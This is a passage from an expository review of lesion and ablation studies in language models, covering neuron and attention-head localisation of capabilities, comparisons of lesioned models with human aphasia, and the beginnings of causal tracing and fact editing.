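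Some parts of grammar do seem to rely on the same units. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used a localiser to find the units involved in 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, and confirmed that these units supported the models' grammar. Subject-verb agreement and other kinds of agreement used the same units (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, 2025). However, agreement is a much narrower category than language.

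### Forty-six tasks in six large models

Han and colleagues, whose lesions to language neurons barely affected reasoning, have the most extensive evidence for separate abilities. They objected that "functional" competence lumps together several kinds of thinking that the human brain keeps apart, and divided their 46 tasks into four domains:

- *Language* (8 tasks), such as agreement, category names and the plurals of invented words.
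- *Formal reasoning* (20 tasks), of which nine involve arithmetic, four logic, and seven computer code or simple procedures such as sorting numbers.
- *Physical reasoning* (9 tasks), such as whether an iron chain floats or whether a glass lampshade breaks when it falls.
- *Social reasoning* (9 tasks), such as how someone feels after losing a competition, or who is whose boss.

Every item came in two versions with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A model got credit only if it preferred the correct answer for both versions. Han and colleagues kept a task only if the model did this on at least 60% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The six models came from four families and had 24 billion to 123 billion weights.

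For each task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching to pick the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between these sets for every pair of tasks, using the same formula as Hanna and colleagues. Then they disabled the neurons for one task and tested the model on another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs. The table shows averages over the six models.

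| Domain | Overlap with tasks in the same domain | Overlap with other domains | Points of accuracy lost in the same domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

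The pattern held in each model separately. The average loss was at least 18.2 points within domains and at most 3.8 points across domains. A clustering program given no information about the four domains also sorted the tasks into nearly the same groups, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

The neurons for the four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, though some language neurons were in early layers. So if the models are modular, they are modular in function but don't have a separate region for each ability.

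Han and colleagues illustrated the separation between language and physical reasoning by asking Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. With its language neurons silenced, the model answered with sound physics but faulty grammar. With its physical-reasoning neurons silenced, it gave fluent but wrong answers. This is a clear double dissociation, but it comes from one prompt, and they silenced the top 5% of neurons to make the effects visible. Lesions that large were far less selective on average than lesions of 0.1%.

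### What the neuron sets have in common

Two tasks in the same domain have a 12.9% overlap in their most important neurons. This is more than four times the 3.0% for tasks in different domains, but it is still low. For two sets of equal size, 12.9% means that about 23 of every 100 neurons in one set also belong to the other. For tasks in different domains, the figure is about 6 in 100, far above the roughly 1 in 1,000 expected by chance. Even tasks in the same domain therefore share only a minority of these neurons, which is less overlap than the word "module" suggests. The shared neurons clearly matter, though, because lesions within a domain would otherwise have done much less damage.

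The average loss of 25.9 points within domains depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has the largest losses and, with 20 tasks, supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1 points, compared with 2.4 points across domains. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain loss falls from about ten to about eight, so the contrast holds under either weighting.

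Social reasoning is less clearly separable from other capabilities. Removing the neurons for one social task lowered scores on other social tasks by 7.9 points, while removing neurons chosen for tasks in other domains lowered social scores by 3.7 points. Han and colleagues tested whether such gaps could arise by chance by shuffling the domain labels thousands of times. Removing social neurons did not harm social tasks significantly more than it harmed other tasks (*p* = 0.074), or significantly more than removing other domains' neurons did (*p* = 0.146). Social tasks did share significantly more neurons with one another than with other tasks. Given these results and the failures of the belief localiser, there is little evidence so far that language models have a distinct set of neurons for thinking about other minds.

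The language domain may also cover less of language than its name suggests. Five of its eight tasks test agreement, and three of those are versions of one task, matching "this" or "these" to a noun. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement share units, so we would expect high overlap among these tasks even if the units for the rest of language were scattered. Hanna and colleagues used a more varied set of formal tasks and found a much weaker contrast.

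Tasks in the same domain also tend to look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks open with the same question, followed by two solved examples and a third for the model to complete. Neurons that handle this layout would be important for all seven tasks and would look like neurons for physics. Han and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the groups merely reflect similar vocabulary and meaning. When they grouped the tasks by prompt similarity instead, the best method, which compares whole sentences, matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, half the score from grouping by neurons. Belonging to the same domain also predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity. But the standardised effect of domain was only 0.14 with the whole-sentence measure, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with cruder measures, so similar prompts could explain a good part of the grouping.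 Swapping the layouts of the arithmetic and physical tasks would separate the effects of domain and layout better than statistical correction.

The other control was GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. It got both versions right on 77% of the language items, but on only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social reasoning items, mostly because it gave the same answer to both versions. Its neuron sets separated language from reasoning, but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning from one another. With language left out, overlap within domains was only 1.57 times the overlap between them. This suggests that the materials and method don't automatically produce four groups. It is weaker evidence against the worry about layout, because a model that barely distinguishes two versions of a problem may also fail to use the layout as a capable model does, so its neurons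 could fail to group by either domain or layout.

### What "sparing" means

The choice of replacement value affects how to interpret the small losses across domains. With Han and colleagues' counterfactual values, a language neuron that responds identically to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 is left unchanged. The model might depend on that neuron to read the problem, but this lesion would not show it. Replacing a neuron's values with zeros or averages does remove its normal values. Those lesions to language neurons also spared the other domains in Qwen2.5-32B, so the sparing is real in that model.

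The method for choosing neurons also limits the conclusion. Attribution patching scored each neuron only at the last token before the answer, and only by how much it helped distinguish two nearly identical inputs. It would never select a neuron that responds to a word earlier in the prompt and does the same thing for both inputs. Han and colleagues' "language neurons" are therefore the ones that help choose the right grammatical form at the end of a sentence, not all the neurons a model needs to process language.

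This probably explains why their result seems to contradict that of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose lesions left models unable to follow any instruction. Those lesions covered ten times the share of units, were made in the residual stream, from which every component takes its input, and targeted units whose activity distinguishes sentences from gibberish. They probably disrupted the models' ability to read, whereas the smaller lesion disrupted word choice. A model can reason while its grammar is faulty, but nobody has shown that it can reason about a written problem without the components it uses to read.

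### Finding a few important attention heads

Removing attention heads causes some of the most dramatic selective impairments. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the five heads that mattered most for each of four capabilities. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so removing each in turn, keeping the most harmful lesion and doing this five times would take 5,120 tests, whereas their method needed only 100 to 400.

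Their shortcut comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. In each test, they knocked out a random set of heads and recorded the model's accuracy. They then fitted one number per head:

accuracy ≈ β₀ + *x*₁*m*₁ + *x*₂*m*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*m*ₙ

Here *m*ⱼ is 1 if the test removed head *j* and 0 if it didn't, β₀ is the accuracy of the intact model, and *x*ⱼ is the estimated effect of losing head *j*. With far fewer tests than heads, many sets of *x* values would fit equally well. The fitting method, called Lasso, chooses among them by minimising

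(squared errors) / (2 × number of tests) + λ(|*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … + |*x*ₙ|)

The second term penalises every nonzero effect, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the model scores about 20 points lower whenever a test removes head 7, whatever else it removes, giving head 7 a large negative effect reduces the fitting error by more than it increases the penalty. Most other heads get an effect of exactly zero.

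The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. Self-repair, in which other heads compensate for a removed one, violates the second assumption. Lesioning random groups of heads reduces this problem because it sometimes removes a head together with its backup, so each gets part of the credit, much as it would with a Shapley value.

The table gives the range of results across six models with 1 to 14 billion weights after zeroing the top five heads for each capability. The last column shows the average loss on four multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and understanding.

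| Capability | Points lost on the capability | Points lost on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 22.8 to 60.5 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Writing code | 6.9 to 49.0 | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Swearing | 21.8 to 80.0 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17.4 to 32.7 | 0.5 to 3.6 |

The mathematics result transfers between quite different tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating heads chosen on school word problems lowered the score on bare arithmetic by 60.2 points, and ablating heads chosen on bare arithmetic lowered the score on word problems by 37.2 points. The arithmetic test was multiple choice, like the general tests, so difficulty with writing long answers can't explain the arithmetic loss. That explanation is harder to exclude for code, because the model has to write a program in both coding tests but only has to choose an answer in all four general tests.

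Two of the heads explain most of the damage to mathematics. Removing only these two lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on word problems by 35 points. Bair and colleagues note that earlier work had identified both heads and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The two heads seem to fetch the numbers rather than do the mathematical reasoning, and a model without the numbers would not reach the right answer even if its reasoning were intact. Bair and colleagues also say that the task-specific heads are necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary tests, models that kept these heads and lost most of the others performed poorly.

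The losses on general tests are small partly because Bair and colleagues excluded some heads before measuring how selective the lesions were. These "universal" heads, which the search sometimes returned, impaired many abilities at once when removed. Removing one from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general tests. The damaged model repeated sentences from its own working, and answered every request in one coding test with the same function for detecting prime numbers. It makes sense to study such heads separately, but the table therefore shows how selective the lesions are only after some of the shared heads have been excluded.

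Other heads turned out to matter for a particular question format. In the two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues looked for heads that supported hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. All three subjects depended on the same one or two heads. Removing just one head reduced the models to guessing on those subjects and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but did not affect three other general tests. The head seems to help answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge, whatever the subject, although testing only biology could have made it look specific to biology.

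Bair and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that larger models localise their abilities more strongly. Among the Qwen models, removing five mathematics heads lowered scores by 31.7 points at 3 billion weights, 60.5 at 7 billion and 23.3 at 14 billion, and the loss on code was largest in the smallest model. The search for these heads is also noisy. With 100 tests, it found on average only one of the two most important mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, as judged by removing each head separately. For swearing in the largest Qwen model, the loss was 32.6 points with a standard deviation of 30.2 across three repetitions.

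### How separate the capabilities are

The evidence for separation is strongest for the highest-ranked components. When Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.05% of neurons for each task, the sets for tasks in the same domain overlapped 5.4 times as much as the sets for tasks in different domains. With the top 5%, the ratio was 1.4. Some of that decline is inevitable, because larger sets drawn from the same pool must overlap more. But lesions also became less selective as the sets grew, and that measurement doesn't depend on overlap. There seem to be a small number of fairly specialised neurons and a much larger number that many abilities share.

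Hanna and colleagues' results fit this picture better than they first appear to. To restore the required 85% of performance, their circuits had to include shared and minor connections as well as specialised ones, which would blur any boundary between domains. They also used smaller models than Han and colleagues, and compared connections rather than neurons. Nobody has applied both methods to the same models and tasks, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters most. Han and colleagues took two of their language tasks from Hanna and colleagues, which would make such a comparison easier.

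There is good evidence for functional modularity in the broad division between grammatical form and reasoning. Han and colleagues found this division when they lesioned neurons using three kinds of replacement, and Hanna and colleagues found it when they tested one task's circuit on another task. The evidence for a distinct set of formal reasoning neurons is also fairly good, although the tasks in that domain share formats, which makes the size of the set hard to judge. The evidence for distinct neurons is less certain for physical reasoning and least certain for social reasoning.

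The specialised components depend on the universal heads and on the few neurons whose loss makes a whole model collapse. These shared parts support every ability researchers have tested. A lesion can remove much of a model's arithmetic and leave its general knowledge nearly intact, but no one has yet extracted an arithmetic module that works without the rest of the model.

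## Lesioned language models compared with people who have aphasia

Accuracy scores measure how much a lesion harms a model, but not what kinds of language errors it causes. Clinicians have detailed terms for such errors because people with aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke, make them in recognisable patterns. In Broca's aphasia, speech comes in short, effortful phrases that lack small words and word endings, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but has little content. People with conduction aphasia speak fluently but have trouble repeating what they hear. People with anomic aphasia, usually the mildest type, mainly struggle to find words.

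Hinton and Shallice designed their reading network to model patients. In 2026 four groups instead damaged general-purpose language models and compared the results with aphasia. If the models failed as patients do, the syndromes might result from how any system has to organise language, whereas different failures would probably mean the syndromes depend more on the human brain. The four groups' conclusions seem to conflict.

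### Removing experts

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared two kinds of model. In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, every token passes through the whole of each MLP layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller networks, called experts, in place of each MLP layer. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. The layer's output is then a weighted sum:

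output = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … , over the chosen experts only

Here *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The model in this study, OLMoE, has 16 layers with 64 experts each, and its router picks 8 of the 64 for each token. Different tokens go to different experts, so the experts may specialise, which makes them natural parts to remove. For comparison, Wang and colleagues lesioned single MLP neurons in OLMo, a dense model.

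To choose which parts to lesion, they trained copies of each model on transcripts from AphasiaBank, a database of speech from people with and without aphasia. One copy learned from 313 samples of Broca's aphasia and another from 63 samples of Wernicke's. They scored each expert or neuron *u* by how strongly its weights were involved in this training:

score(*u*) = sum, over all training steps and all weights *w* in *u*, of |gradient of *w* × *w*|

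They then destroyed between 0.5% and 2% of the experts or neurons, starting with those that had the highest scores. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 of the 1,024 experts. In the main experiment, they did this by overwriting the weights of those experts or neurons with random numbers.

Wang and colleagues tested the damaged models on a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test. Scores range from 0 to 100, and one below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The models' scores fell steadily as the lesions grew, and targeted lesions lowered them more than random lesions of the same size. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster than the Broca lesions, while in the dense model the two types of lesion led to similar final scores. Wang and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models separate the two syndromes more clearly.

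That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the score measures the severity of aphasia, not its type. One lesion may lower the score faster than another because it does more harm. The evidence about type comes mainly from example replies to "How are you today?". OLMoE answered only "Yes" after the Broca lesion, and OLMo replied "You are not an AI model." after the Wernicke lesion. A separate classifier could usually tell Broca-like from Wernicke-like text, but Wang and colleagues applied it to the models they had trained on patients' speech, not to the lesioned ones.

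The random lesions are also a weak control. The parts that matter for learning patients' transcripts may matter for any text, in which case removing them would do more harm than removing random parts. A better control would be to remove parts chosen by training on the speech of healthy people. The cut-off for aphasia also means little here, because the undamaged models scored only 93.97 to 94.82.

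### Scoring models and patients on the same scale

Clinical tests of aphasia rely on pictures, gestures and spoken answers, which a text model can't handle. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025), in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, worked with speech-language pathologists to adapt one for text. It has four parts:

- *Connected text*: five open requests, such as "Tell me about your first job." A rater marks the presence or absence of 19 features, including made-up words, missing function words and wandering off topic.
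- *Word comprehension*: five questions with six options each, such as which animal has a mane.
- *Sentence comprehension*: five yes-or-no questions, such as "Are babies watched by babysitters?"
- *Repetition*: five items to copy exactly, from "house" to a full sentence.

A computer can score the last three parts by simple rules, but rating connected text is difficult even for experts. On 82 texts rated by more than one pathologist, the pathologists' agreement was only 0.286, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, and the pathologists' majority rating was 0.255. Gemini is therefore about as reliable as a human rater, but only large differences in its ratings are informative.

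Roll and colleagues used this rater in their study of random weight masks. They made 2,528 lesions in their five models and scored 112,426 outputs. They also scored 6,000 human texts from AphasiaBank, 1,000 from each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers.

Lesions to attention and MLP layers produced symptoms about equally often, but the symptoms differed. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after attention lesions and 59.4% after MLP lesions. MLP lesions led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention lesions led to relatively more symptoms affecting sound and fluency, such as false starts.

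The differences between models and people were much larger, as the table shows.

| Symptom | Human texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in lesioned models than in people with aphasia. Clinicians recognise a syndrome by symptoms that tend to occur together, so Roll and colleagues looked for such pairs in 561 texts that pathologists had rated. They found 33 pairs that were at least modestly associated in the human texts and three in the texts from lesioned models. Under a fixed rule, 50 of the 306 human texts and none of the 255 model texts fitted a classical syndrome.

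Some of the contrast comes from the method. In the main experiment, the models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages repetition loops. When Roll and colleagues let a model choose its tokens partly at random and penalised repetition, attention and MLP lesions still had contrasting effects, but the similarity between human and model symptom patterns changed. The ratings were also unreliable, which is another reason for caution about individual symptoms.

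One of their tests avoids both problems because it needs no generated text and no rater. They measured the probability that the models assigned to the human transcripts. Lesioned models still assigned higher probability to healthy speakers' texts than to patients' texts, and the size of this difference didn't depend on the lesion. If a lesion made a model's language more like a patient's, one would expect the difference to shrink.

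Lesions of this kind are also less informative in larger models. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after damaging a single layer of a model with 7 billion weights, and had to damage several layers at once to see any.

### Matching individual patients

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave the model a narrower task in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They had results from 278 people with aphasia on the Philadelphia Naming Test, in which a person names 175 pictures. Each answer falls into one of seven categories. The table gives examples for a picture of a butterfly.

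| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly |
| Semantic error (related meaning) | moth |
| Formal error (similar sound) | buttercup |
| Mixed error (both) | dragonfly |
| Unrelated word | table |
| Neologism (not a real word) | flitterfly |
| No response | silence, or "I don't know" |

A patient's profile consists of seven counts, one for each category. To reproduce these profiles, Yang and colleagues showed the pictures to LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes both images and text, after adding noise to the weights in one of its 40 language layers:

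*w* → *w* × (1 + ε)

Here ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. They varied the layer, the share of its units that they damaged (10% to 100%) and σ (1.1 to 2.0), which gave 40 × 10 × 10 = 4,000 settings. These lesions are heavy, because even at σ = 1.1 about 18% of the affected weights change sign, turning excitatory connections into inhibitory ones or the reverse. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds, which made 200,000 damaged versions of the model.

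Yang and colleagues counted a category as a match if the model's count was within two standard deviations of the patient's, based on the natural variation among people who had taken the test twice. For 79.5% of patients, at least one damaged version matched all seven categories, and for 97.8% at least one matched six or more.

These figures describe the best of 50 random versions at the best setting for each patient. The median result at the same setting was much lower, with all seven categories matched for 37.4% of patients and at least six for 55.8%. Some categories also had wide tolerances. For neologisms, the tolerance was about 23 answers, while the average patient produced only 14.

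The choice of damage also favoured a good match. In a preliminary round with 81 patients, damaging the model with noise matched all seven categories for 64.3% of them, compared with 44.9% and 35.5% for two ways of removing units. Yang and colleagues chose noise partly for this reason. They argue plausibly that partial damage resembles a stroke better than complete removal does, but the match can't count as independent evidence for that.

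The matches don't show where in the model a patient's problem lies. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues damaged only units among those that picture naming engaged most. The median results matched at least six categories for 58.3% of patients, compared with 59.4% when the damaged units were chosen from the whole model. Very different settings could also fit the same patient. One patient's profile matched both after mild noise in 10% of the units in layer 10 and after stronger noise in 30% of the units in layer 34. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a setting as a compact description of a patient's errors and make no claim about the patient's brain.

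The model had the most trouble producing formal errors, which are real words that sound like the target. At its most susceptible layer, these made up about 8.4% of its answers, compared with an average of 38% among the patients who mainly made this kind of error. Yang and colleagues explain that the model doesn't index its words by sound. Damage easily produces a non-word that resembles the target, but turning "butterfly" into a similar-sounding real word requires looking up words by sound.

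### Searching for a syndrome

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes the most direct search for a particular type of aphasia. The researchers first trained a classifier to sort texts into five classes: healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, conduction or anomic aphasia, and "model scrambles". The last class covers failures that no patient would produce, such as stray brackets or endless loops. The classifier correctly labeled 83.3% of the human transcripts held out from training.

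The researchers then searched for attention heads whose removal would produce the chosen type:

1. Remove each head by itself, and rank the heads by how probable the classifier finds the target type in the model's answer.
2. Remove heads together, in that order, until the probability exceeds 50%.
3. Put back any heads that aren't needed to keep it above 50%.

The search covered seven models, two requests (to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich) and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia). It succeeded in 38 of the 42 combinations. A similar search that used resemblance to patients' transcripts instead of the classifier succeeded in only two. One successful lesion removed 101 of the 1,600 attention heads in Llama-2-13B. When asked to tell the story of Cinderella, the lesioned model wrote "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me.",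 though it still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story.

The same classifier guided the search and measured its success, so the search could have favored texts that it mislabeled. Mislabeling can't explain most of the successes, because human experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels for the lesioned models' answers, but each success is only one answer to one prompt.

The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia also had many heads in common. For the same model and task, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one. Across all pairs, the lesions shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. The search therefore found no separate components for the two syndromes.

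The effects of the lesions were also fragile. For most heads, restoring that head alone while the model read the prompt removed the aphasia-like pattern. But 80% of the resulting answers were scrambled, and only 13% looked like healthy speech. This suggests that the lesions did not simply remove the machinery for grammar, because restoring part of it should then usually have improved the grammar.

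### Why the studies disagree

The four studies differ most in how the researchers chose the damage.

| Study | How they chose the damage | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Parts most involved in learning patients' speech | Larger drop in a clinical score than after random lesions | The score measures severity, not type |
| Roll and colleagues | Every type of weight matrix, without selecting for a result | Symptoms largely unlike those of patients | Unreliable ratings, and a method that encourages loops |
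| Yang and colleagues | Best match for each patient | All seven categories matched for 79.5% of patients | One task, and many settings fit the same patient |
| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | Search guided by a classifier | Target reached in 38 of 42 combinations | Each success rests on one answer |

A search can find a match even if matches are rare. Suppose each lesion has a probability *p* of resembling a certain patient by chance. If a researcher tries *N* independent lesions, the probability that at least one resembles the patient is

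1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.001 and *N* = 4,000, the researcher has about a 98% chance of finding at least one match, even though 999 in 1,000 lesions don't match the patient.

Real lesions aren't independent, but Yang and colleagues' own controls show the same effect. One randomly chosen damaged model matched at least six categories for 13.4% of patients. When they drew five models at random and kept the best, the figure rose to 34.9%, and with the full search it was 97.8%. They also generated artificial profiles with the right range of counts in each category but without the model's particular combinations of counts. The best of five of these matched 25.8% of patients. The model's errors therefore resemble patients' errors somewhat more than chance would explain, but most of the 97.8% comes from the search.

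Searching for a lesion that matches a patient can show that some lesion produces the patient's pattern, while Roll and colleagues measured which patterns damage usually produces, so both results can be true. The studies also used different tasks. Seven categories of single-word answers are easier to match than the mixture of symptoms in a whole passage, so part of the disagreement might remain even if the studies chose lesions the same way.

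Fitting a model to a patient is normal scientific practice, and earlier modellers of naming errors did it too. The important test is whether the fitted model predicts something that wasn't used to fit it. People with Broca's aphasia, for example, have it whatever they talk about, not only when they talk about Cinderella. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tested the models with Broca or Wernicke lesions on other prompts, and only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The models were still impaired, with a median of 4 correct answers to the Text Aphasia Battery's 15 short questions, compared with 8.5 before the lesion. The lesions therefore damaged language in general, but the intended syndrome appeared almost only in the answers that the search had used to select them.

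A second experiment makes it unlikely that the classifier was unable to recognise the types in answers to new prompts. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations on patients' transcripts and on those of healthy speakers, then added it to the activations of an undamaged model, a technique called steering. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers, compared with 1 of 139 answers from lesioned versions of the same models. The models evidently represent how each type of aphasia appears in text. An undamaged model can use that information to imitate a patient, so steering reveals little about the effects of removing part of a model.

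Yang and colleagues haven't yet tested their fitted models on any task other than naming. They acknowledge that naming measures only part of a person's language ability, and cite a study of 382 stroke survivors in which naming alone missed about 37% of people who had trouble with repetition and comprehension. A strong test would be to fit a damaged model to a patient's naming errors and then predict how well that patient repeats sentences.

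### How a stroke differs from a network lesion

Even a lesioned model that passed such a test would differ from a patient in several ways. When a clot blocks an artery, the stroke damages whatever tissue that artery supplies, along with fibres that connect more distant regions. Broca's area lies close to regions that control movement, so many people with Broca's aphasia also have a weak right arm. The two problems occur together because the regions are close together, not because speech and arm movements depend on the same mechanism. Some of the symptom pairs that Roll and colleagues found in people, but not in models, may have a similar cause.

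An MLP layer in a language model has no equivalent of the brain's spatial layout. If a researcher swaps two neurons in the layer along with all their weights, the model's output stays the same, so no neuron has a natural neighbour. Damage to a random half of one layer is therefore not much like a local brain injury. Network lesions do have the advantage of being exact and reversible.

In the weeks and months after a brain injury, surviving regions also reorganise, and patients learn ways around their difficulties. The people in Yang and colleagues' study had had their strokes an average of 3.9 years earlier, so their errors reflect recovery as well as damage. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn after it is lesioned. The self-repair seen in transformers is only a recalculation within a single run, and it doesn't improve with practice. In this respect the damaged models are closer to patients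 just after a stroke, but Yang and colleagues' data don't include such patients.

A stroke can also reduce activity in distant brain regions that it left intact, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. These regions may recover weeks later. In a transformer, a lesion changes the input to later layers, but those layers keep their weights and work normally as soon as they receive normal input. Earlier layers aren't affected until the model processes its own altered output as input.

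Locating a function from brain lesions is harder because of diaschisis and because injuries in different places can cause the same symptom. Aaron Boes and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping in 2015 to deal with the second problem. Researchers use a map of connections in healthy brains to find the regions linked to the site of each patient's lesion. If lesions in many different places link to the same network, they attribute the symptom to that network.

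Researchers dispute whether such networks are specific to their symptoms. Some regions have connections to much of the brain, so they might appear in the results for almost any symptom. Critics objected to small samples and arbitrary statistical thresholds in 2020, and in January 2026 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues questioned the method's foundations. Researchers who lesion a language model can record every activation in the same model before and after the damage, so they don't need to infer distant effects from a map of other individuals. Language models are therefore good for testing such methods, but a method that works in them could still fail in brains.

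Patients also differ in their brains, education and experience of language before they fall ill. By contrast, the 200,000 damaged models in Yang and colleagues' study all came from one original model, like repeated injuries to a single person. Roll and colleagues' 112,426 outputs came from five models, two of which are instruction-tuned versions of others in the set. Samples this large make the results for those models more certain, but they provide little evidence about language models in general.

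Finally, a text model doesn't speak or hear its own words, so it can't have the slow, effortful articulation that helps clinicians recognise Broca's aphasia. Transcripts preserve some traces of it, such as false starts, but a model could produce those because its training data included transcripts. The repetition test also measures something different in a model, because a patient has to hear a sentence, remember it and say it, while a model copies text that is still in its input.

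### Retraining a damaged network

Some researchers have tried to model recovery by retraining a damaged network. David Plaut did this in 1996 with a reading network and found that recovery depended on the site of the lesion. In a second simulation, retraining on words for unusual members of a category improved untrained words more than retraining on typical members did. This suggested an odd strategy for therapy, practising "penguin" before "robin". Swathi Kiran and Cynthia Thompson later found a similar effect in a small group of people with aphasia.

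Language models have not reached that stage. Yang and colleagues report that Wang's group had earlier retrained the surviving parts of a lesioned mixture-of-experts model and partly restored its language. This recovery is unsurprising, since the model acquired language through training. It would be useful for therapy only if the exercises that helped the model most also helped the matching patient most.

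In 2026 Kiran and colleagues published a double-blind randomised trial of "digital twins", computer models of individual patients, in people with bilingual aphasia. The trial concerned predicting treatment outcomes, a much harder test than reproducing errors a patient has already made. Yang and colleagues hope that damaged language models could eventually serve as digital twins, but they haven't tested whether their models respond to treatment as patients do.

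### What the comparison still supports

Several findings don't depend on assuming that a model resembles a brain. The effects of damage to a language model depend on where it occurs. Yang and colleagues' model named 20.2% of the pictures correctly on average after damage to its first language layer, and 71.9% after damage to its last. Roll and colleagues also found that early layers mattered more, and that lesions beyond about 70% of a model's depth had almost no effect on symptoms.

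The two studies agree less about which symptoms come from which layers. Made-up words were most common after damage to early layers in Roll and colleagues' text models, but after damage to late layers in Yang and colleagues' picture-naming model. The type of damage, the task and the models all differed, so it isn't clear which of these explains the conflict. For now, nobody can infer where an unfamiliar model is damaged from its symptoms, the way neurologists sometimes can with a patient.

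Clinical descriptions are also useful in themselves, because a list of symptoms can distinguish two models that have the same accuracy but fail in different ways. One may repeat itself while the other drifts off topic. Roll and colleagues use clinical terms only to describe such symptoms and don't claim that any model has aphasia.

The lesioned models could produce most of the individual symptoms of aphasia but rarely combined them as patients do. This is evidence against the idea that damage to any system that processes language will produce the human syndromes. It fits the view that the syndromes depend on how human brains learn and organise language, although the fact that the models don't speak or recover from damage could explain some of the difference.

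Han and colleagues found that language models separate grammatical choices from reasoning to a fair degree. But the aphasia studies provide no good evidence that the models are similarly modular within language, with separate components for the grammar that fails in Broca's aphasia and the meaning that fails in Wernicke's. The most direct search for such a division, which examined attention heads, found mostly shared components.

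## Rewriting a single fact in a model's weights

A lesion can show that a model needs a component to state a fact, but not that the component stores the fact. A stronger test of storage is to rewrite the component's weights so that the model gives a different answer, then check that its other answers stay the same. Engineers also want to edit single facts this way, because retraining a large model to correct one outdated fact is very expensive.

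Some of the best-known editing methods grew out of experiments on where models store facts. Damai Dai and colleagues used gradients to find neurons associated with a fact in BERT, an early transformer, then changed those neurons' weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for whole layers instead. They called their search method causal tracing and their editing method ROME, for "rank-one model editing".

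### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is the noise-based version of the three-run sufficiency test described earlier. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the state from the clean run at one token and one layer.

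If *P* is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, then

total effect = *P*clean − *P*corrupted

indirect effect of a state = *P*restored − *P*corrupted

Suppose noise lowers the probability from 60% to 10%, and restoring one state raises it to 40%. The total effect is 50 points, and that state's indirect effect is 30 points.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete correctly. The average total effect was 18.6 points. Restoring a state helped most in the last layers at the end of the prompt and in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The first result is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. At the last subject token, restoring the state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average.

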